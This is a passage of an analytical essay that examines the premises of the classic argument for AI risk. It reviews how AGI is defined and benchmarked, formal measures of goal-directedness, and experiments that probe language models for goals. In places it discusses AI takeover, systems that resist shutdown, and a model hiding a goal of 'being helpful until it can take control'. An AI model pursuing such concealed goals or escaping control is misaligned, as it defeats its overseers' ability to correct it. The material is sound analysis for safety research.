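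The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier model GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% in a standard harness, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set this 99.9% against an older model's 7.8% in the standard harness. The leaderboard's figure for GPT-6 matches the score from the harness that preserved reasoning, so the 100% for GPT-6.2 probably comes from that harness too.

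ARC Prize also measured efficiency by counting actions. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who completed it. In the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence of fast learning within a game. But the count leaves out what Astra had learned in training, including any practice on similar puzzles, which Chollet's definition also requires us to take into account.

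The tests can also give conflicting results. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the first two versions but only 2.55% on the third. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, although it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

Chollet's definition is relevant to premise 6, because people trying to stop a system would confront it with situations it had never practised. It is also relevant to premise 2, since research often requires new skills. But a low score would not be very reassuring, because a system that needed millions of examples to learn to break into computers could still break into them once it had learned.

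### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of ten abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

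| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The models scored zero for storing memories because they could not retain what they learned from one session to the next. If a colleague had explained to them how to format a balance sheet, they would have needed the explanation again later that week.

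*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to the equal weights. A system could earn 9 points for speed but be unable to store new memories, and Reynolds doubts that we could call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90 in total but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores.

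*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averages that penalise imbalance between abilities. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean (the square root of 90 × 10) is 30%. The harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more, is 18%. Fourati averages over a range of such formulas, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the ordinary average in Fourati's data) to 24%.

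Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on the second ARC test, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since the two percentages measure different things. GPT-6.2's 95.8% on the same test does not show whether it can remember what happened last week. Another, technical problem is that the geometric mean is zero for any list that contains a zero. Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 only by replacing its zero with a tiny positive number, and a smaller number would have produced a lower score.

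*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies other choices that the psychological theory does not settle, such as how to adapt human tests to machines and which memory aids to allow. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it.

Of the definitions discussed here, this one fits premise 1 most closely, because it compares AI with people ability by ability. But it leaves out physical skills and specialist professional knowledge, so a system could reach 100% without being able to do every office job. It also does not directly support premise 6. A well-educated adult cannot normally overpower humanity, so a machine with the same abilities would need another advantage, such as running in a million copies.

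### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that separates performance from generality. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them, performance is how a system "compares to human-level performance for a given task", and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the higher levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is an example of a narrow Virtuoso system.

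The scale suits the argument's vocabulary, since "Competent" or "Expert" could replace "matches people" in premise 1, and "Superhuman" could replace "far surpasses every human being" in premise 2. But a system's level depends on what "most" means. A system might outperform 99% of skilled adults at 70 tasks out of 100, but only 20% of them at the other 30. It would be a "Virtuoso" if "most" means more than half of the tasks, but not even "Competent" if "most" means at least 80 of them.

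*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the scale classes every system as either narrow or general, however many fields it covers. They suggest five levels of breadth instead. Google DeepMind itself has since published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI with people rigorously enough. It proposes a list of cognitive abilities to test, an approach closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

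### Easy questions and famous proofs

Breadth is hard to judge because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for most people but that at least one leading model had got wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The set consists of 136 original questions and three close variants of each.

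The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each. The same five models averaged 86% by that standard. If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on every try, it would give all sixteen correct answers only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because a model answers most questions correctly every time and fails a few repeatedly.

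About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. Yet in the same year AI helped produce computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Someone who had seen the model only count mugs or only produce proofs would misjudge how well it could do the other.

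However, the best models did better on the original questions than people, who got 91% right, even though the researchers had designed the test to expose models' mistakes. The exam is therefore not simple evidence that AI falls short of people. The 91% is also inflated, because Kelly and colleagues had removed any question that fewer than three out of four people solved. The human participants were not asked to answer sixteen times. If they had an independent 91% chance of being right each time, they would get a whole group right only about a fifth of the time, although their errors would probably cluster too.

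People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Models with such uneven results are borderline cases of "human-level AI", which makes the term vague.

### Whether general AI has already arrived

Astra's ARC score led to public argument about whether AGI had arrived. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, one kind of AGI already had, because they labelled systems of about 2024 "Emerging AGI", their lowest category of general AI. Whether GPT-6.2 is now "Competent" depends largely on how many tasks count as "most".

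Other definitions are much harder to satisfy. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a single missing ability disqualifies a system, whatever it can prove. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Legg and Hutter's measure has no threshold, so we can use it to rank systems but not to decide which of them are general.

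*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists further definitions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", so the results of *Humanity's First Exam* are directly relevant to his definition. Another definition requires AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. Some business agreements reportedly define AGI in terms of profits.

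Two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they set different thresholds for it. To find out whether they disagree about anything else, we could ask each to name a task that current systems can't do. They might disagree about whether a system can remember what it learns during months of work, or cope with a job whose aims keep changing. Tests could settle those disagreements.

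The threshold matters because, according to premise 2, rapid self-improvement will begin "soon after" AI matches people. If a writer says that AGI has arrived but means only the "Emerging" level, that prediction does not yet apply. A critic who requires a perfect score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale makes the opposite mistake by concluding that the danger must be far away.

### Whether the argument needs generality

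A system may be dangerous without matching people at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and another could carry out complex attacks on power grids or banks. "Self-sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. "Recursive AI" could do all the research needed to build better AI without human help. Premise 2 requires that ability, but not unrelated ones such as judging music well.

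The rest of the argument could therefore hold even if Premise 1 were false, provided it relied on a few abilities such as planning, persuasion and research instead of generality, as Carlsmith's version does.

There is still a reason to care about breadth. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that AI would be most dangerous if it combined high autonomy, intelligence and generality, which it says only humans have done so far. People can exploit a serious weakness in a less general system. Müller and Cannon pointed out, for example, that a machine that understands only chess can't plan anything outside the game. But a weakness protects people only if the system can't avoid tasks that expose it. Trouble counting objects in photographs would hamper a robot burglar far more than a program that steals money by computer.

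The system might also find a substitute for the missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text to read at once, and they warn against mistaking this for real breadth. The warning makes sense for a definition based on human cognition. In an argument about risk, a substitute that works matters as much as the ability it replaces, though Hendrycks and colleagues expect this substitute to fail on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated information.

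Reliability raises a similar issue. In *Humanity's First Exam*, nearly every model could get at least one answer right in sixteen tries at a group of questions, but some of the weaker ones rarely got all sixteen right. One success may be enough for a system that can keep trying to deceive people until somebody believes it, but a system has to succeed every time if its first failure would alert people and lead them to shut it down. Anyone who argues that unreliable AI is harmless is assuming that its failures will have consequences like these.

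### Cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals

Even a system with every human mental ability might have little power. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals in general, and argues that much discussion of superintelligence confuses the two. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People might then design better machines, but Vinding observes that many machines already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double at most twice.

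Vinding calls the resulting mistake a "motte and bailey" argument, in which someone moves between a claim that is easy to defend and a more ambitious one. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, then a more intelligent system is by definition better at achieving goals. But this definition doesn't show that a system with better reasoning, memory and planning can achieve whatever goals it has.

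Legg and Hutter's informal definition can also be read as confusing cognitive ability with power, but their formula mostly avoids this. All agents play the same games with the same possible actions, so none can win by being richer or owning better machines, and a high score is therefore evidence of cognitive ability.

Vinding's examples are more effective against explosive economic growth than against premise 6. A system that could take over or disable existing power stations wouldn't have to build more efficient ones to threaten people. Vinding finds such a takeover extremely difficult to imagine, because running modern technology requires so many people to cooperate. A defender of premise 6 has to explain how a system would get that cooperation or do without it, which can't be learned from a test of reasoning. Some access may come with the system's job. For example, OpenAI promotes Astra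 for professional work using computers and web browsers.

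## Defining a goal so that having one is a testable claim

Premise 3 of the classic argument is that a very capable AI system will have a goal. Writers often make this more precise by describing the system as maximising the expected value of a utility function. Without further restrictions, that description fits any system, however it behaves. An observer can write a utility function that gives 1 to each action the system takes, in the circumstances where it takes it, and 0 to every alternative. The system then gets the highest possible total, and any system that behaved differently would get less.

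After watching a broken robot jerk its arm at random for an hour, an observer can write a function that gives 1 to each jerk at the moment it happened. If the battery died after forty minutes, the function gives 1 to lying still after that. The robot has maximised this function perfectly, and the observer could have written such a function whatever the robot had done. Yet the robot has no use for money or computers and won't resist anyone who switches it off. If "goal" has this empty sense in premise 3, that premise can't support the conclusion in premise 5 that the system will take resources that people need.

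The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point in 2018 to argue against the idea that mathematics alone shows that advanced AI will have goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarises his argument as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. The reply calls this technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

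### Coherence arguments

That connection comes from "coherence arguments", of which Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a well-known statement. They start from the observation that inconsistent preferences can be expensive. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. They start with tea and pay to exchange it for cocoa, then the cocoa for coffee, then the coffee for tea. They now have the drink they started with but are three pence poorer, and a trader could repeat the same swaps.

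In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales sets out the argument from such cases to a prediction about AI. It relies on a theorem about preferences between gambles. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: it can compare any two gambles, even if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
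- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its preferences, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

The argument then needs three claims, all of which Bales rejects, at least in their strong form. The first is that a clever trader could inflict a guaranteed loss on any agent that breaks one of the conditions. The second is that advanced AI will not be open to such losses. The third is that knowing a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

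Continuity is a problem for the first claim. An agent that violates it might want a holiday but refuse any risk of a fatal crash, however small. It would pay a penny to remove that risk whether it was one in a hundred or one in a trillion. The agent gets something it values for its penny, even if the trade may look foolish, so it doesn't suffer a certain loss. Bales thinks this gap can be repaired, for example by assuming continuity to keep the model simple.

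His doubts about the second claim matter more. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every director is consistent. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards survive because few people are in a position to exploit these circular preferences, and the same may be true of AI systems. A fraudster can also cheat a perfectly consistent agent by giving it false information. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is intractable, and developers could spend the effort of making a system consistent on improving it in other ways. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often.

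The third claim runs into the problem of the twitching robot. Expected utility theory lets an observer choose which beliefs and which values to attribute to the agent. Someone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella may have expected a dry day or may enjoy getting wet. Even the tea drinker's trades can be explained this way, because the drinker may value the trades themselves, or may like tea better after switching to cocoa first.

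### Simple goals about outcomes

Defenders of coherence arguments say this reply misses their concern. They worry about systems with simple utility functions over outcomes, such as how many paperclips exist, rather than a machine that values its own past trades. They argue that training tends to favour systems that behave as if they had a simple function of this kind, because developers usually grade results. A system that wastes its budget on trades that return it to where it started scores poorly, and training changes it.

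This is a good answer, but it changes what supports premise 3. The theorem doesn't establish whether a system cares about outcomes, so the evidence has to come from how developers train it. Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards goals. That conclusion is about the right strength, though Grace later questioned where the pressure would lead.

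The restriction to simple functions also needs a test, or anyone could call their preferred function simple. Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson about optimisation power provides one: a statement of the goal should be shorter than a list of the behaviour. "It tries to win at Go" passes easily, but a utility function for the twitching robot fails because it is as long as the record of the robot's twitches.

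### Dennett's view and the mouse

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already suggested that people are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, but saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because a description that gives it a goal is about as short as one that doesn't. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo is at the other extreme, because a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while the goal of winning is easy to state and predicts a great deal about its behaviour.

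MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this standard into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy is a measure of randomness. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at one end. The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe the causes at work. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse sees where it is and moves one way, and it either gets the cheese or doesn't.
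2. Choose a decision and a possible goal. Here the decision is the mouse's move, and the utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Predict what a mouse with this goal would do at every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal.
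4. Find the prediction that fits the real mouse best, and calculate how much better it does than a coin toss.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is then a mouse that does so with probability 0.8. To score a prediction, take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each move the mouse made, and average the results:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

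A coin toss gives every move a probability of one half, so it scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| Moves towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that never goes near the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because step 3 covers every average utility a mouse could achieve, including those worse than chance. The score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and missing the cheese every time is as unlikely as finding it every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. Anyone making an argument about risk should do this, because otherwise a system that reliably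 keeps people alive would get the same score as one that reliably kills them.

### What the measure guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score:

- Changing the zero point or the unit of the utility function makes no difference. If the cheese is worth 2 instead of 1, and missing it −2, the 80% mouse still scores 0.19.
- The score is zero for a system that acts completely at random. It reaches its maximum when the system always takes the only best action, or always the only worst one.
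- A system scores zero for any outcome that it cannot affect.

The first property avoids a problem that undermined several measures of optimisation power. A cruder method would apply one fixed formula for how strongly utility influences behaviour to every system. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the prediction would score −0.13, and doubling the utilities would improve the score to −0.018, as if the mouse now wanted the cheese more.

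The maximum score in the second property depends on the size of the task. It is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 6.9 for ten such choices, because ten choices provide more behaviour that could be evidence of a goal. A higher score on a longer task therefore reflects the greater evidence available to an observer and doesn't imply a stronger desire.

The third property rules out some silly attributions of goals. For example, a weathercock doesn't have the goal of making the wind blow from the west, however often it points west.

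The calculation also works when the goal is unknown. The observer names the things that the system might care about, tries many utility functions over them, and reports the highest score. This brings back the triviality problem in a milder form. If those things include the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer leave out the actions and consider only their effects. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

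They also prove that if a system can influence a later outcome only through some earlier condition, it scores at least as highly for the earlier condition as for the later outcome. A machine working towards something next week must therefore also look goal-directed towards some state of the world tomorrow. Someone watching for danger needn't wait a week, but can't use the score to tell a final goal from a means to it.

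MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated board where wind pushes the player towards a cliff. As they made a good player act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, the player still acted perfectly, but its score for the real goal fell because more policies could now reach it. When the program instead searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The player always went to the nearest goal squares, so the program could fit a narrower goal that included only those squares.

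### Goals compared with rival explanations

Beating a coin toss is a low standard. A clockwork toy that follows the walls of a room is far from random, and some goal about where it should be might predict its path quite well. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare each goal with a rival explanation. They call a system a "device" if the best account of it is a rule linking what it senses to what it does, and an "agent" if the best account is a goal that it pursues fairly competently. They start by treating the two as equally likely and then apply Bayes' rule:

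probability of an agent = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

*A* is the probability that the agent explanations, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same for the device explanations.

In their test, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. It is either an agent, which wants to reach one of the balloons, or a device, which reacts only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell to less than one in a hundred million. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability rose to 99.9%. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because blind reactions were very unlikely to get it there. When it followed the walls, it counted as a device, because "turn right at a wall" explained the path better than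 any of the goals the test considered, although someone might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

One result depended entirely on the observer's assumptions about agents. The triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to another. An observer who assumed that agents never change goals would have been almost certain that the triangle was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the same path indicated that it was almost certainly an agent.

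The observer's computing power also matters. A long enough rule can contain a planner with a goal, so any agent is also a complicated device. For an observer with unlimited computing power, describing an agent by such a rule adds at most a fixed length. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency "relative".

Every policy is the best one for some reward function, so it is trivial to say that a policy has a goal in that sense. But some policies are best for many more reward functions than others, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) bases its measure on this difference. It compares two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly the best for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided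 by its probability under the first. Suppose there are 1,000 possible policies, and the second method produces a particular one 2% of the time. That policy's score is 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20. If both methods were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 20 to 1 that the policy came from the second.

They also consider "sparse" rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, on the theory that a system has to look far ahead to earn them. Because the exact ratio is hard to calculate, they train a second program to guess which method produced a policy. The program worked in small artificial environments with ten states, and there is a tentative first version for language models.

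In the small environments, the most useful clue to whether a policy was goal-directed was whether it stayed where it was, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that kept moving and kept their options open looked more goal-directed. Mathematical work on power-seeking identifies the same features, so there is a risk of counting the same evidence twice. If someone uses this definition to show that a system has a goal, they add little by then pointing out that systems with goals tend to keep their options open, because keeping options open already contributed to the system's score.

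### The objection that a score describes the observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

In one version of the grid, there is no cheese. The mouse may search every corner, but no path is better than any other, so its search looks the same as aimless wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole ends up the same as one that doesn't care. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives zero in such cases, as its third property requires. They would answer that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that the goal is absent. This is correct, but it means that a low score is limited evidence that a system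 lacks a goal. For example, a robot that would take over a building if it could, but can't yet open a door, scores zero for the goal of taking over the building.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask exactly what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or keep it for later, or only to stop being hungry. Any of these goals would send it to the same end of the grid. Similarly, a tennis player trying to win may play the same match as one trying to win by a wide margin. The best-fitting goal for the simulated player on the windy board was narrower than its real one, which shows that this problem can arise even in a very simple world.

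Testing whether a mouse has a goal is even harder when a second mouse competes for the cheese, because each one's best move depends on what it expects of the other. A mouse that walks away may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The standard calculation treats everything outside the system as part of a fixed environment, and methods that allow for rivals quickly become too slow to use. Premise 6, that people will be unable to stop the system, concerns this sort of contest.

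One possible test for whether a system has a goal is to look inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' internal numbers to another program, which did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. The experiment gives this conclusion little support, because the tasks were to sort points into two groups, which is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here, and a different method of inspection might have succeeded. Their better argument is that different mechanisms can serve the same goal, so a program trained to recognise the goal in one system may miss it in another.

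They are open to the view that such measures are useful tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions openly and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

### What behaviour can't reveal

An observer who knows a system's goal exactly may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for systems that choose the best action according to their own internal model of the world.

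Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works, and so have the people watching it. Now it has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that the AI might hold about why the treatments work. Both fit every observation so far, but they lead to opposite choices:

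| Expected recoveries | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing patients, under both sets of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under one set | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

The AI gives existing patients treatment B, but however many times we watch this, we will not learn which treatment it would give the new patients.

The problem is worse when the new situation is less familiar. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes rule out a decision if the new condition was already common among the patients the AI treated. Watching the system in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But past behaviour rules out nothing if the system learns that something has changed and the observer has no idea how, or if the observer doesn't know how the system's real goal relates to the results they can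 see. Assuming that the goal and those results usually agree restores a little information.

These theorems count against confident predictions of either kind. If an AI system behaves well in an office, we can't infer from this alone that it would behave well with control of an army. Nor can we infer that a system that relentlessly pursues one goal in a game would do the same outside it.

### Using an observer's measure in a risk argument

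The observer has to choose which outcomes to consider, which rival explanations to allow and which situations to include. Once those choices are written down, the rest is calculation that other people can repeat. They can also test the result by checking whether the goal attributed to the system predicts its later behaviour. The choices are most harmful when somebody makes them after seeing the behaviour they are meant to explain, as with the utility function for the twitching robot.

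Most of the classic argument doesn't need more than this. A person who plays chess against Stockfish will lose whether or not the program "really" wants to win, provided that the hypothesis that it is trying to win predicts its moves. Premise 3 could therefore be restated: the hypothesis that the system is trying to bring about a certain outcome predicts its behaviour better than any equally simple rule about its reactions, including when someone blocks its usual route to that outcome. The last condition matters most for premise 6, where people are trying to block the route.

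Reassuring arguments have to meet the same standard. Saying that a language model "only predicts the next word" is reassuring only if that description predicts what the model will do in the situations that worry people, and does so better than the hypothesis that the model has a goal. The description may be accurate, but it is also accurate to describe AlphaGo's network as a list of numbers, and that doesn't help an opponent work out whether they will lose.

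A claim that a system has a concealed goal is much harder to support in this way. Suppose someone claims that a system that is helpful in every test will stop being helpful once it has the chance to take control. "Be helpful" and "be helpful until you can take control" predict the same test results, so they get the same score for fit, and a preference for simple goals favours "be helpful". The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how training shapes goals, inspection of the system's internal workings, or a test in which the system believes it can take control.

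## Testing language models for goals

Premise 3 of the classic argument, that a very capable system will have a goal, is hard to test on language models because a failure may show a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. A model asked to build the tallest tower it can might build a short one because it can't measure the blocks, or because it can but doesn't, and the tower would look the same either way. Success is ambiguous too, because a model that follows its prompt may have no aim beyond following it.

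### Using an ability fully

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated ability from effort by testing the parts of a task on their own. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − result of random choices)

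In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks from a set of up to five, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but a reading is typically wrong by about a tenth. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers asked it for the height of a single block and recorded the error. They then simulated the towers that a model with errors of that size would build if it always picked the two blocks it had judged tallest.

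Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. It gains 1.5 centimetres over random picking out of a possible 2, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A model that measures less accurately and could average only 16 centimetres scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are shorter.

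The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disturbances and irrelevant text, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below the full mark of 1 on some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The longer text in the larger tasks did not explain this drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when it first had to choose which towers to build.

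The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order mostly matched how far they got in rebuilding a tower that the researchers had toppled. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Urging one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. A model that made only half an effort on every task would seem less able than it is, and could still score 1. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that in theory the method could avoid confusing a system's goal with its capacity to reach it.

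A low score may also reflect a competing aim. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt, so their results can't show whether a model had other goals. The low scores of 2025 are also not very reassuring about later systems, since developers have many reasons to train models that use their abilities fully.

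### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and inspected its internal workings. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model could see the whole map, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything. It made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal's position rather than to a familiar layout.

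The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in 100% of trials. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of trials. About 97% of all moves were the best available, but of the few that did not follow a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model collected that key in 67% of trials and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

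The experiment shows that something besides the assigned goal affected the model's behaviour, but not that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Such an association might draw the model off course only when a key is nearby, whereas a model with the goal of collecting keys should go a long way round to get one, and find another route if a wall is in the way. The experiment did not test for this difference.

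The researchers used probes, which are small programs trained to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid and was right for roughly 70% to 75% of squares. Its predicted positions for the model and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones, even on the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls. The activations therefore contained an approximate map of the grid, which became harder to recover after the model had reasoned about its move.

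A second probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from just before the model began to reason, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activations from just after the reasoning, it got 66.5%. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer sequences. With them, the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to have had a rough plan several moves ahead.

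The blurred map helps distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of a goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the map had been accurate. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of these moves probably fit the map by luck, since two of the four possible directions often bring the model closer to the goal.

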